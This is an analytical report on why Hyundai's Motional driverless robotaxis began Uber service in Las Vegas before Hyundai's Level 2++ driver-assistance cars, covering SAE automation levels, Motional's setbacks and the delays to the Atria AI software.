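# Why Hyundai's driverless robotaxis reached US streets before its Level 2++ personal cars

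## The two products and the terms used for them

Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean maker of Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars, is bringing automated driving to the road in two products. One is a robotaxi, a car in a managed fleet that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Motional, a self-driving company that Hyundai controls, has run robotaxis in Las Vegas since 2 December 2026. The other is a driver-assistance system for the cars that Hyundai sells to the public. It is meant to handle city streets while the owner supervises from the driver's seat, and no Hyundai customer will have it before the second half of 2028, at least nineteen months after the Las Vegas launch. The industry calls the robotaxi Level 4 and the driver-assistance system Level 2++, so Hyundai's order looks wrong to anyone who reads the levels as steps to be completed in sequence.

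The robotaxi is an electric Hyundai Ioniq 5. A ride costs the same as a conventional one, according to *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (Nam, 2026). For personal cars, Hyundai so far has only a roadmap. *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving by 2029* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company aims to start mass production of a Level 2+ system in the first half of 2028 and a Level 2++ system in the second half, both with Nvidia technology, followed by its own system in the second half of 2029. American dealers may get the cars later than those dates.

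### The companies

Hyundai and its affiliate Kia are together the world's third-largest carmaker, selling more than seven million vehicles a year. Motional is a US company that Hyundai founded in 2020 with Aptiv, a car-parts maker. Hyundai now owns a majority of it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). Uber, the ride-hailing company, connects Motional with passengers through its app. 42dot, Hyundai's software company near Seoul, develops Atria AI, the group's own driving software for personal cars. Nvidia, the US chipmaker, supplies Hyperion 10, a reference set of computers, sensors and software that Hyundai will use from 2028 while Atria AI matures.

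Motional and the personal-car programme are separate organisations with separate software. 최 (2026), in *자율주행없는 車 안팔린다"…현대차, 엔비디아 협업·아트리아AI 개발로 '투트랙'*, reports from a press day at 42dot that Park Min-woo heads both 42dot and the AVP division, which develops driving systems for Hyundai and Kia cars. Park therefore oversees both the Nvidia-based system and Atria AI, while Motional, which is based on another continent, develops the robotaxi software. Hyundai has Level 4 in the sense that it controls a company that has it, but the engineers working on next year's Hyundai or Kia cannot necessarily take that software and switch some of it off.

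In The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026), Jeon Byung-wook, who heads the AI and autonomous-driving research centre at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, says the AI models for Level 4 and Level 2++ cars are "fundamentally not shareable" because a Level 4 car carries many more sensors and developers build its model to match them. That is probably too strong as a general rule. The same article describes Tesla's plan to use the same hardware and AI in its customers' cars and its robotaxi, and Hyundai itself wants to extend Atria AI to Level 4 eventually. His claim is plausible as a description of Motional's and Hyundai's software in 2026.

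### What the levels mean

The levels come from SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes standards for vehicles. The current edition of its document on the subject, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has six of them, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving wherever a human could drive). Three matter here:

- Level 2: the system supports the driver in both steering and speed, and the driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed.
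- Level 3: the system drives under defined conditions, and a human must drive after an alert or an evident fault in the vehicle.
- Level 4: the system drives under defined conditions, and nobody needs to take over to reduce the risk.

SAE cautions that such one-line descriptions are not the definitions. The full definitions in the previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divide driving into three jobs and assign each to the human or the system. The first is steering and controlling speed. The second is watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The third, which engineers call the fallback, is dealing with the situation when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the human does the rest. At Level 3 the system also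 watches the road and responds to it, and the human handles only the fallback. At Level 4 the system does all three jobs.

An unprotected left turn, made across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, illustrates the difference and is a fair test of city driving. *서울 도심서 끼어들기·비보호 좌회전 대응... 현대차 ‘아트리아 AI’ 첫 공개* (함, 2026) reports that Atria AI handled such turns in central Seoul when Hyundai first showed the software in public.

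A car with a Level 2 system may enter a junction, wait for a gap and make the turn by itself, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. They must watch the oncoming lane and the pedestrians on the side street, and brake at once if the car starts to pull out in front of a van. They cannot wait for a warning, because a Level 2 system cannot recognise some events and may not recognise this one.

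A Level 3 system designed for junctions like this one would let the human look away while it found the gap and made the turn. If a radar sensor failed halfway through, the system would alert the human and keep driving for at least several seconds while they took over. That is a long time to be in the path of other traffic, which may be why SAE International's examples of Level 3 mostly involve slow traffic on freeways.

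A passenger in a Level 4 robotaxi can sleep in the back while the software drives. If the radar fails, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop without human help. If roadworks close a side street and the software finds no way through, a remote employee can send the car a new path around the cones. SAE International calls this remote assistance rather than remote driving because the system on board still does all the steering and braking.

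The system's design determines these roles, regardless of what people do in the car. A Level 2 driver who reads messages during the left turn is negligent but is still the driver. Similarly, a system designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during trials with a safety operator, a trained employee who sits behind the wheel and can take control. Motional's cars carried safety operators on Uber trips earlier in 2026. Removing them did not change the level, but it meant they were no longer there to catch the system's mistakes.

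### Why a higher number need not mean a harder task

Every level from 1 to 4 comes with an operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Describing a system requires both its level and its operational design domain, which SAE International treats as independent of each other. SAE illustrates this with the airport shuttle. Driverless people movers have run at Level 4 for decades, but they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everyone else out, so they have few situations to handle. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build despite its lower level.

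The 2021 edition states explicitly that the level numbers do not rank systems by merit or technical sophistication, or imply an order of deployment. The experts The Korea Daily consulted also argue that the levels describe how driving and responsibility are divided, and that Level 4 is not necessarily the more difficult technology.

At the same junction, in the same weather and traffic, Level 4 is clearly harder than Level 2++, because the system must get the left turn right, or at least fail safely, with nobody there to correct it. Level 2++ could be the harder job only when the operational design domains differ, and those of Hyundai's two products differ a great deal. Motional's cars have to manage the left turns inside one service area in Las Vegas, while a Level 2++ car will have to handle whatever junction its owner drives to, with a human there to correct its mistakes.

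A Level 4 system must also check that it is inside its operational design domain and must not operate outside it. Level 2 systems do not have to meet these requirements, and the driver may have to know where the system is unreliable.

### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Neither label is in the SAE scheme. SAE International ruled out fractional levels such as 2.5 in its 2021 text, saying they make it unclear what the human does and what the system does. The same objection applies to a plus sign. A Level 2++ system is a Level 2 system, so the human remains the driver and supervises at all times, however well the system drives.

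The labels do give buyers some idea of where the system works. KSL's *Hyundai Motor to roll out in-house driver-assist system in 2029*, a Reuters report from September 2026, explains that "Level 2+" generally means a more capable driver-assistance system for highways, while "Level 2++" means one that can also handle more complex city driving, much as Tesla's FSD (Supervised) does. Other writers use the labels differently. Lee describes Level 2+ as letting drivers take their hands off the wheel, The Korea Daily describes Level 2++ that way, and the Reuters report associates hands-off driving with Level 3.

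Whether the driver's hands are on the wheel is therefore a poor guide to a system's level. A driver whose hands are off the wheel but whose eyes are on the road is still supervising, so the system is Level 2. Once the driver may look away, the system is at least Level 3. The Reuters definitions avoid this confusion because they are based on the type of road, and they apply in the rest of this report.

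### What Hyundai drivers have now

Hyundai and Kia have for years sold a plain Level 2 system in the United States called Highway Driving Assist. On a highway, it keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and a later version can help with a lane change once the driver signals. The driver keeps their hands on the wheel and watches the road. Highway Driving Assist does not follow a route through city streets, stop at a red light or attempt the left turn described above. A Level 2++ system would add these abilities.

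Launching Level 2++ in personal cars is different from launching robotaxis in Las Vegas. Dnistran reports in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* that Motional started with "a handful of vehicles" and plans to add more gradually. A company that runs a handful of cars in one city can inspect them every night, keep them off the road in bad weather and withdraw them all within hours if something goes wrong. People who buy a mass-produced car keep it for years and drive it wherever they like. An option on such a car has to be ready before production starts, at a price buyers will accept, and Hyundai and Kia sell in some 190 countries. The robotaxis' earlier arrival therefore means less than it seems to. It would be fairer to compare the 2028 date for personal cars with the date when Motional runs thousands of cars in many cities, which it does not yet do.

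### The reasons reported so far

The Korea Daily put the question directly on 4 December 2026, two days after the launch, and its article offers five reasons.

- Responsibility: the driver of a Level 2++ car must supervise and is liable for accidents, whereas at Level 4 the manufacturer or the transport operator answers for them.
- Restricted area: a robotaxi company can teach its system the roads and traffic of one place intensively, which makes some of the work easier.
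- Software method: developers of Level 2++ systems favour end-to-end models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of data to turn camera images into driving, while robotaxi companies also rely on detailed maps and on rules written in advance.
- Sensors: Level 4 cars carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, along with many cameras and radars, while Level 2++ cars rely mainly on cameras and on the human.
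- Price: a robotaxi can recover the cost of its equipment by saving a driver's wages, and a family car has to sell at a price that families can pay.

The article is thinly sourced, citing only unnamed experts and one unnamed industry insider apart from Jeon. Still, the reasons are sensible, and together they partly explain how a Level 4 taxi can come before a Level 2++ car.

These conditions do much less to explain why Hyundai's Level 2++ car is not due until 2028. Tesla already sells a system of this kind to customers who must supervise it, drive far beyond any one city, and care about the price, so these conditions alone cannot keep a Level 2++ car off the market. The Reuters report points to a delay in Hyundai's own software, which was planned for late 2027 and is now planned for late 2029.

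## How Motional reached driverless rides in Las Vegas

Motional was late too. The company and its partners promised driverless taxi rides in Las Vegas for 2023, but paying passengers first took them on 2 December 2026. Meanwhile, one of Motional's two founding owners stopped funding it, the company laid off about 40% of its staff, and the public could not ride in its cars for nearly two years.

### Lyft, Uber and the promise of 2023

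Motional grew out of two early self-driving start-ups: nuTonomy, founded by people from MIT, and Ottomatika, from Carnegie Mellon University. Aptiv bought both and later moved them into Motional, the joint venture it formed with Hyundai in 2020, according to Motional's *Press Kit*. By then the team had spent two years carrying passengers in Las Vegas for Lyft, Uber's main US rival, with safety operators at the wheel.

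Motional had driverless vehicles on public roads by 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Hyundai-backed AV company Motional gets back on the road* (2026). In November 2021 its chief executive said the service would launch in Las Vegas in 2023 and the fleet would then expand worldwide, according to Fortune's *Motional’s driverless taxi fleet will expand worldwide after Vegas 2023 launch* (2021). Motional's first driverless Uber ride came five years after its first driverless cars reached public roads.

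In August 2022, Motional and Lyft offered the public its first rides in the Ioniq 5 robotaxi (Motional, 2022). Karl Iagnemma, then Motional's chief executive, said the launch showed that the company was on track to go fully driverless in 2023. By then, Lyft's earlier service with Motional had introduced more than 100,000 riders to automated cars.

Motional's work with Uber began in May 2022, when its cars started delivering Uber Eats orders in greater Los Angeles. Later that year, the two companies signed a ten-year agreement covering deliveries and passengers. On 7 December, they opened supervised rides in Las Vegas, again aiming to remove the operators in 2023, and planned to expand the passenger service to Los Angeles afterwards (Motional, 2022). A month later, Hyundai (2023) still scheduled the robotaxi's launch for late 2023.

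That launch did not happen, but Hyundai did start producing the Ioniq 5 robotaxi for Motional in 2023, about three years before the car carried an Uber passenger with nobody at the wheel.

### Aptiv stops paying and Hyundai takes over

Aptiv withdrew its financial backing in early 2024. Hyundai invested a further $1 billion, and in May 2024 Motional cut about 40% of its workforce, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., relaying a report by the technology news site TechCrunch. Motional also halted its commercial operations that year. The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026) describes Motional as fighting for its survival.

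Laura Major, who joined Motional in 2020 as its technical chief and now runs it, gave a different account to Tech Brew in January 2026. She said the company had a safe driverless system in 2024, but it was too expensive and too hard to carry over to new cities. Motional therefore chose to pause its commercial work and rebuild its driving software around newer AI methods.

Both accounts can be true. Losing a funder left Motional with less money to run a service it could not afford to expand, and better AI gave it another use for Hyundai's money. But Major's version does not fully explain the missed date. If the old system was safe enough to drive without an operator, Motional could have opened a very small driverless service in 2023, much like the one it has now. The company may have seen no point in launching something it would have to replace, or the system may have been further from ready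 than she suggests, but the published accounts do not confirm either explanation.

Hyundai's exact share of Motional is also unclear from these sources. Motional says only that Hyundai has a majority. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Motional to roll dice in Las Vegas for Ioniq 5 robotaxi launch*, written after a press visit in January 2026, puts the share at "some 90 percent" and says that Hyundai has acquired Aptiv's stake. Tech Brew reported the same month that Aptiv had significantly reduced its stake, which implies that it kept some. Hyundai could own about 90% with Aptiv still holding a small remainder. The 90% figure is the best available, but it comes from one newspaper, not a company filing.

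The same newspaper reports that Hyundai has invested roughly $3 billion in total. This is a running total and the later figure, so it probably includes the $1 billion from 2024. It is less clear whether it also includes what Hyundai paid for Aptiv's shares. That money would have gone to Aptiv, so Motional may have had less than $3 billion from Hyundai to spend on engineers and cars.

### The restart

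Motional came back in stages. It started late in 2025 with a supervised taxi service for employees in Las Vegas, and by December it was also running cars there with nobody in the driver's seat, though the public could not yet book driverless rides. Major (2026) mentions taking one that month in *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas*.

Motional announced its return in January 2026, during the CES technology show in Las Vegas. The company and its owner set a new deadline of the end of 2026, according to Hyundai's *How Motional’s Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible* (2026). Motional already had 109 vehicles, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, and ran 50 to 65 of them a day in two shifts, five days a week. About 20 people in a control centre monitored them through live video and vehicle data.

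Journalists took demonstration rides of around ten miles with safety operators on board. The operator on Tech Brew's ride never intervened, although the car stopped suddenly when an oncoming vehicle tried to turn at the same time. On another ride, the car waited behind a badly parked truck until the way was clear. These rides gave some idea of how the cars drove, but a few uneventful trips could not show that Motional was ready to remove the operators.

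On 13 March 2026, Motional and Uber reopened the service to the public with an operator in each car (Motional, 2026). This pilot tested the taxi business at least as much as the driving. *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026) presents this phase mainly as a way to collect passengers' opinions before the operators left. David Carroll, who heads commercialisation at Motional, likewise said in an interview in Hyundai Motor Group's *Motional’s Las Vegas Robotaxi Pilot* that the main focus was riders' average rating. Motional also planned to record how the cars handled pick-ups, routes and unexpected situations, and to train its software on the results.

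It lasted a little under nine months. During that time, Nevada's transport regulator approved an Uber subsidiary to charge for driverless rides. Motional also went through safety reviews by Hyundai, Uber and the testing company TÜV SÜD, which are listed in its *Put to the Test*. The operators left the Uber cars on 2 December, four weeks before the new deadline.

Supervised operations in Las Vegas began in 2022 but were later paused, and the driving software had changed by the time the service resumed. At the driverless launch, the present system had been carrying the public for less than nine months. News reports of the launch tend to simplify this history. Choi (2026), in *Hyundai robotaxi*, and Nam both describe supervised operations since 2022 but omit the pause, so a reader could easily assume that the launch followed four years of steady testing.

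### Taking a ride

Motional has no app for passengers, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026), so they request rides through the Uber app. Uber may match a request for UberX, Uber Electric, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric with a robotaxi. Passengers can select autonomous vehicles under "Ride Preferences" to improve their chances, but this doesn't guarantee a match.

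If Uber assigns a robotaxi, the app notifies the passenger, who can accept it or switch to a car with a human driver. Passengers can switch even if they missed a setting earlier, and the fare is the same either way.

The passenger then has to get to a place where the car can stop. Hyundai Motor Group says taxis and ride-hailing cars cannot pull over at the kerb on the Strip, the long boulevard of casino hotels, and must use designated zones. These are often crowded with luggage, shuttle buses and open car doors. When the supervised service opened in March, Motional named the zones at two hotels on Las Vegas Boulevard, Resorts World and Encore at the Wynn, and another stop at the Westgate resort. Downtown, the car can pick people up at hundreds of kerbside points. The cars also serve Town Square, a shopping district near the airport.

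When the car arrives, the passenger unlocks it with the Uber app. A recorded voice reminds passengers to wear seat belts, and the car sets off once the passenger presses "Start Ride" on the rear screen or in the app. During the trip, the screen shows the route and a simple picture of what the sensors have detected, such as traffic lights, cones and pedestrians. Passengers can change the temperature and choose between English, Spanish, French and Korean. At the end, the voice reminds them to check for their belongings.

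Staff help both the passengers and the cars. A passenger with a problem can reach a person through the Uber app or the car's screen, according to Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). Passengers can also use the screen to ask the car to pull over, as InsideEVs, a website about electric cars, reported from CES. Other staff provide the remote assistance described earlier. They can suggest that the car avoid a particular road, for example, but they do not steer it, according to AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), a machine-written digest of other reports.

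### Where the cars go, when, and how many there are

The service runs from noon to 10 p.m. every day, Dnistran reports, and Motional plans to extend those hours. Las Vegas attracts robotaxi companies partly because its visitors want transport around the clock, which lets an expensive car earn money for more of the day. By operating only ten hours a day, Motional misses much of that advantage, including late-night fares.

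Passengers cannot take a Motional car to or from the airport, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., which cites TechCrunch. That is a large gap in a city with roughly 40 million visitors a year, even if Town Square is near the airport. The service also stays off highways, according to AiSeek.

Motional's cars can drive on highways, at least with an operator. In January, one handled dense highway traffic well during a demonstration ride for Tech Brew. Eleven months later, Motional still excluded highways from its first driverless service. The company evidently set a narrower operational design domain for that service than the range of roads its cars had driven under supervision.

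The size of the fleet is uncertain. Neither Motional nor Uber appears to have announced a number, and the usual description is Dnistran's "handful." AiSeek reports fewer than two dozen cars in the Uber app at launch, but it is a machine-written digest, so this is weak evidence for an upper limit.

Motional told Dnistran that it aims to have hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026, but that target includes cars used for testing and development. Motional has set no clear date for driverless rides in Pittsburgh. Since it already had 109 vehicles in January, it could come close to the target without putting many more taxis on Uber. According to AiSeek, faster growth depends on cheaper sensors and computers and on a new vehicle that Motional expects to develop with Hyundai.

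### Counting the miles and the rides

Published figures for Motional's mileage differ, and the more recent one is smaller. In January 2026, Tech Brew and Korea JoongAng Daily both reported over 2 million autonomous miles. Reports of the December launch gave over 1 million.

The smaller figure most likely covers only Las Vegas. Focal News and Dnistran both tie it to that city, while the larger figure describes the company's whole record. Motional also tests in Pittsburgh and has tested in Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore, so another million miles elsewhere is plausible. If so, the larger figure includes the smaller one, and adding them would count the Las Vegas miles twice. It is less certain when the count began. Nam attributes the 1 million miles to the pilot that began in 2022, but the team had been driving in Las Vegas since at least 2018.

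Neither total is a count of driverless miles. The Las Vegas figure includes trips with safety operators on board, and AiSeek reports that Motional has not disclosed how many miles it drove with no one in the car. Both totals also combine miles driven with the old and new software, so they do not show how far the system now carrying passengers has driven.

Motional also often cites a total of 130,000 rides, which its press material describes as given with Lyft and Uber over more than six years. Counting from 2018, six years ends in 2024, when the company paused, so the total seems to include rides from before Motional existed. It has not visibly grown since the restart, as the company used the same figure in January, March and December. Focal News attributes the figure to earlier pilot programmes, which would explain why the 2026 rides have not changed it.

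In February Major referred to 130,000 "customer rides and deliveries" in three cities, but in March described the same number as rides given to the public. Some of the 130,000 may therefore have been Uber Eats orders.

Many of the rides probably also took place in older cars. Lyft's 100,000 riders had all travelled before the Ioniq 5 joined the service in August 2022. That figure can't be subtracted from the 130,000 rides, because several riders can share one ride. Still, the 130,000 rides are mostly evidence of experience with pick-ups, passengers and crowded hotel entrances, and little evidence of how well the present software drives.

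### The lead that Motional lost

Hyundai's taxi was always scheduled to come early, so it did not simply overtake the company's personal cars. Under the original Motional date and the former software date, the taxi would have launched in late 2023 and Hyundai's own Level 2++ software in late 2027, about four years later. The gap is now roughly two and a half to three years, because Motional slipped by about three years and the software for personal cars by two.

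Motional also came close to having no lead over Hyundai's personal cars. Aptiv, which had owned Motional jointly with Hyundai since 2020 and presumably knew its prospects about as well, decided to stop funding it. If Hyundai had done the same in 2024, its first automated car for city streets might well have been the one it plans to sell in 2028. Hyundai's money kept the taxi programme alive, but the technical and legal differences between Level 4 and Level 2++ were not why Hyundai stayed. Those differences can explain only how a company that had missed its first deadline so badly could then begin driverless service with a few cars, on selected streets, for ten hours a day.

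## Why Hyundai's system for personal cars slipped to 2028 and 2029

Hyundai's personal-car programme missed its dates as well. Its targets have changed as follows:

| System | Earlier target | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 for highways, in the Genesis G90 and Kia EV9 | 2023 | No date |
| Hyundai's own software, Atria AI | Late 2027 | Second half of 2029, at Level 2++ |
| Level 2+ with Nvidia technology | None | First half of 2028 |
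| Level 2++ with Nvidia technology | None | Second half of 2028 |

Only Hyundai's own software has slipped by two years. Hyundai added the Nvidia-based cars to its plan to fill the gap, so the delay for customers is shorter. If buyers accept those cars, the ones who hoped for a better highway system in late 2027 will wait some months longer, and the ones who hoped for city driving will wait about a year longer.

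Even the two-year figure may compare two different products. The September 2026 Reuters report describes the 2027 project only as "proprietary driver-assistance software", without giving a level, but describes the 2029 system as Level 2++. If Hyundai originally meant to start with highways, some of the extra time is going into developing a more difficult system.

### The Level 3 system that never arrived

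Hyundai had already failed to deliver another system for personal cars, the Level 3 Highway Driving Pilot. Hyundai had promised it for two expensive models, the Genesis G90 saloon and the Kia EV9, a large electric SUV.

Hyundai's promise still looked credible at the end of 2023, when a law firm's newsletter, 화우's *자율주행차 관련 입법동향* (2023), listed both cars as due to get the system and said Hyundai already had the technology. Honda and Mercedes-Benz had Level 3 cars on the market by then, but Hyundai repeatedly postponed its launch. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai hits a pothole on the road to robotaxis* (2025) attributes the delays to continuing technological limitations. Park Min-woo, who now runs the personal-car programme, said in September 2026 that Hyundai was considering lidar for Level 3, but gave no date.

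Hyundai was having trouble turning driving software into a product well before it postponed Atria AI. It retreated from Level 3 before Park joined, so his later decisions cannot explain that retreat. Missing a Level 3 system doesn't prove that a Level 2++ system will be late, because Level 3 is harder in one important respect. The car has to handle the driving alone until the driver takes over.

### Song Chang-hyeon's plan and Park Min-woo's

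Hyundai tried to solve its software problem by buying 42dot, a software start-up, in 2022. The sellers included Song Chang-hyeon, who had founded 42dot in 2019 after working as technology chief at Naver, the Korean internet company. Song stayed on to run 42dot and later also headed Hyundai and Kia's AVP division.

Song's larger project was the software-defined vehicle. In a conventional car, dozens of small computers from different suppliers each control a few parts, such as the brakes, the windows or the lights. Changing how they work together is slow because each supplier writes its own code. A software-defined vehicle has a few central computers, and the carmaker can update their software remotely, much as a phone maker does. Automated driving depends on this work because it needs a powerful computer, a fast connection to the cameras and reliable control of the steering and brakes, as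 well as a good driving model.

Song concentrated on building the software in-house, then left abruptly in December 2025. Park arrived from Nvidia in January 2026 and took over both of Song's jobs. He had also worked at Tesla, according to 황's *'박민우 체제' 반년···현대차, 엔비디아로 먼저 달리고 '아트리아'로 승부 본다* (2026).

Park kept the in-house software but stopped relying on it for the first cars. The late-2027 date came from Song's time, and Hyundai presented the new schedule eight months after Park took over. New managers often find it easier to abandon a predecessor's deadline than their own, so the project may have fallen behind some time before Hyundai announced the delay.

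### The press day of 11 September 2026

Park presented the schedule to journalists at 42dot's headquarters in Seongnam, south of Seoul. He described a two-track strategy. Hyundai would use Nvidia's technology, which it regards as proven, to get cars to customers sooner, while 42dot and the AVP division kept developing Atria AI so that the group would eventually have its own technology.

For Atria AI, Park gave each period a task, as 최 reported:

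- Until the end of 2027, engineers will improve the basic functions: driving, parking and active safety, which covers features such as emergency braking.
- In 2028 they will collect edge cases, the rare and awkward situations that driving software handles badly, and use them to make the system safer.
- In 2029 they will prepare for safety certification abroad, including in North America and Europe.

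Under the new timetable, engineers will finish improving the basic functions at about the time the old plan had the software going on sale. Work on edge cases and foreign certification comes afterwards and takes up almost exactly the two years that Hyundai has added. Either the old plan left far too little time for these tasks, or the basic functions are well behind where Song expected them to be, or both.

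Park had a different explanation. He said Hyundai could have launched Atria AI earlier if it had put everything into doing so, but it might then have mass-produced a half-finished Level 2++ system that was further from the company's ultimate goal, which he called the "North Star". He also warned that customers disappointed by a system released too early are slow to trust the company again.

Park's other argument was about staff. He said the biggest failure he had seen at Tesla and Nvidia was exhausting people in a rush to finish the most immediate task. Using Nvidia's technology for the 2028 cars would let Hyundai concentrate its own engineers on Atria AI. He described the 2029 date as the result of that decision, and Lee quotes him calling it "a strategic choice".

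The staffing argument is the more convincing of the two. Once a driving system is on sale, engineers have to adapt it to each model, investigate complaints and fix faults, so they aren't available to work on the next version. If Nvidia's system goes into the first cars, part of what Hyundai gains is more time for its own engineers.

The argument about a half-finished product is weaker, because carmakers can now improve a car after they sell it. Hyundai is planning to do this. Byun (2026), in *Hyundai’s 42dot to close gap with Tesla, Waymo in autonomous driving*, reports that the hardware for the 2028 cars has enough spare computing power for remote updates over seven or eight years. Hyundai could in principle have released a modest version of Atria AI in 2027, limited it to easy roads, and extended it later. Park's concern about trust is a fair reply, but it is a commercial judgement that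 a company whose software was simply late would also have good reason to make.

Park's view of the market is also hard to reconcile with the schedule. At the same event he said that cars without automated driving would become hard to sell. He would not say whether this would happen next year or the year after, but thought it was much closer than people used to expect. If it happens in 2027, Hyundai will have no new system to offer. In June he had told a transport-technology conference in Seoul that companies were past the stage of showing off technical superiority and now competing to deploy their existing technology more widely and quickly, according to 설 (2026), in *현대차 박민우 "자율주행 예외 데이터,연간 800만대 양산 체계로 극복*.

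Having two tracks eases some of this tension. Park wants speed from the Nvidia cars and patience with Atria AI, and Hyundai can have both if the Nvidia cars arrive on time. Even so, their 2028 date is not very fast, given that Park thinks the market may turn in 2027.

Journalists had little chance to judge for themselves whether Atria AI could have launched earlier. 42dot showed them videos of a test car driving through central Seoul, including in rain and rush-hour traffic, with no obvious intervention by the driver. But 최 (2026), in *사람 눈 대신 카메라가 본다…현대차 SDV 테스트카의 자율주행은[현장]*, points out that the company had chosen the videos and the journalists did not ride in the car. The videos make it plausible that the software can handle much of city driving, but they don't show how often it fails, which would decide a launch date.

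### Why the Nvidia cars take until 2028

Park's reasons apply to the 2029 date, but they do not explain why the first Level 2++ car, which does not need Atria AI, will take until the second half of 2028.

Hyundai has to build Nvidia's computer and driving software into its own software-defined vehicle design, according to 김 (2026), in *2028년 엔비디아, 2029년 자체 '아트리아 AI'…현대차그룹, 자율주행 '투트랙' 양산 속도전*. This partly explains the delay, and it means that any trouble with the vehicle's central computers or electronics would hold up the Nvidia cars along with Atria AI. The highway functions come first, and the city functions follow about half a year later.

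Hyundai also changed course late. Park, who led the move towards Nvidia, joined only in January 2026. From then, Hyundai has allowed itself about two years to reach the first Level 2+ car and at least two and a half to reach Level 2++. That doesn't seem unusually slow for a large carmaker putting new computers and sensors into mass-produced models. If Hyundai had made the same decision in 2024, it might have had such a car in 2026 or 2027. Song's preference for in-house software was reasonable, but it left the company without a substitute when the software was late.

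### What the chairman said

Reporters asked Chung Euisun, Hyundai Motor Group's executive chair, about self-driving when he opened an electric-car factory in Ulsan on 3 December 2026, the day after Motional's launch. "It is true that we are lagging behind," he said, comparing Hyundai with Tesla and Chinese cars, Nam reported.

Chung blamed slow cooperation between hardware and software developers. He said Hyundai was a traditional carmaker and the two groups had different ways of thinking that took time to reconcile. According to *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future* (Lee, 2026), he said these "bottlenecks" were in the company's research and development centre and insisted that Hyundai had not been idle.

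He gave no examples, but such a problem could easily arise. Hardware engineers at a carmaker have to settle a design years before production, because suppliers need time to make the parts and a mistake can mean a recall. Software engineers expect to keep changing their work, and may not know in 2026 how much computing power or which cameras their model will need in 2029. The hardware team must either wait for an answer, which delays the car, or go ahead without one, which limits the software team to whatever the car has.

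In the remarks Nam quotes, Chung said that in two to two and a half years there would be more automated cars on the road, and organisations such as the US road-safety regulator and the consumer-research firm J.D. Power would begin rating them. Chung said Hyundai needed to do well in those ratings. This goal is more cautious than the promise to catch up in two years that several reports, including Nam's own paraphrase, attribute to Chung.

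Two to two and a half years from December 2026 is December 2028 to about June 2029. If Hyundai keeps to its schedule, its Nvidia-based Level 2++ cars will be on sale by then but Atria AI will not, so the cars Chung hopes will impress the raters will use Nvidia's software.

### A choice and a bottleneck

Park calls the 2029 date a choice, while Chung describes a bottleneck. The two explanations are partly compatible because they cover different periods. Chung was explaining why Hyundai's software was not further along by 2026, and Park was explaining what he decided to do about it once he was in charge. Although the project was already late, Park could still choose between rushing it and giving it more time.

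These explanations conflict over how much freedom Park had. He said Hyundai could have been faster with an all-out effort. But if hardware and software engineers were struggling to work together, more effort might not have helped much and could have made the confusion worse. Park did not say how much earlier the launch could have been. If it was two years, the delay was mostly his choice, but if it was three or four months, nearly all of the delay was forced on him.

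The evidence favours the bottleneck as the larger cause. Hyundai had already missed its Level 3 dates under earlier management, and under Park's timetable, engineers will still be working on basic functions throughout 2027. Chung's account is also more credible because executives seldom volunteer that their departments could not cooperate, whereas they like to describe delays as strategy. Park's choice probably added some time to the Atria AI schedule, and it certainly determined what Hyundai would sell in the meantime, but it does not explain why the company needed a stopgap.

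### The failed evaluation in Gwangju

On 2 December, the day Motional's driverless cars began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas, Hyundai failed a driving evaluation in Gwangju, in south-western Korea. The Korea Automobile Testing & Research Institute, a state body, conducted the evaluation. The failure forced Hyundai to postpone its field demonstrations in the city, according to Lee.

The evaluation was part of a government trial. In April the transport ministry chose Hyundai and two smaller developers, Autonomous A2Z and RideFlux, to test automated cars across Gwangju's 500 square kilometres (Asia Business Daily, *Hyundai Motor, Autonomous A2Z, and RideFlux Join Gwangju Autonomous Vehicle Demonstration City*). The city plans to use 200 cars, including Ioniq 5s, and to move in stages to Level 4 (설, 2026, *광주서 자율주행차 200대 달린다⋯"E2E 전환·데이터 확보 서둘러야"*). Safety operators will stay on board until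 at least mid-2027.

Hyundai develops driving software in Gwangju and also supplies vehicles for the trial under a scheme that the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport (2026) set up in March. The vehicles were also late. *반년 늦어진 광주 자율주행 실증도시…피해는 스타트업 ′몫′* (이, 2026) reports that Hyundai's slow deliveries put the project half a year behind, while the start-ups kept paying engineers and field staff. By the end of November, the three developers had received 105 cars to convert, according to *Gwangju to launch real-road autonomous car trial* (Ko, 2026), and the ministry had scheduled the first one to start on public roads on 30 November.

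Lee doesn't say which car or software Hyundai put forward for the evaluation. At the September press day, 42dot displayed an Ioniq 5 robotaxi intended for Gwangju, and 최 reported that the company planned to use the trial to check a Level 4 version of Atria AI. The car that failed was therefore probably an Ioniq 5 running Atria AI, and nothing links the failure to the Nvidia system. The car would have looked much like the taxis in Las Vegas, but those run Motional's software.

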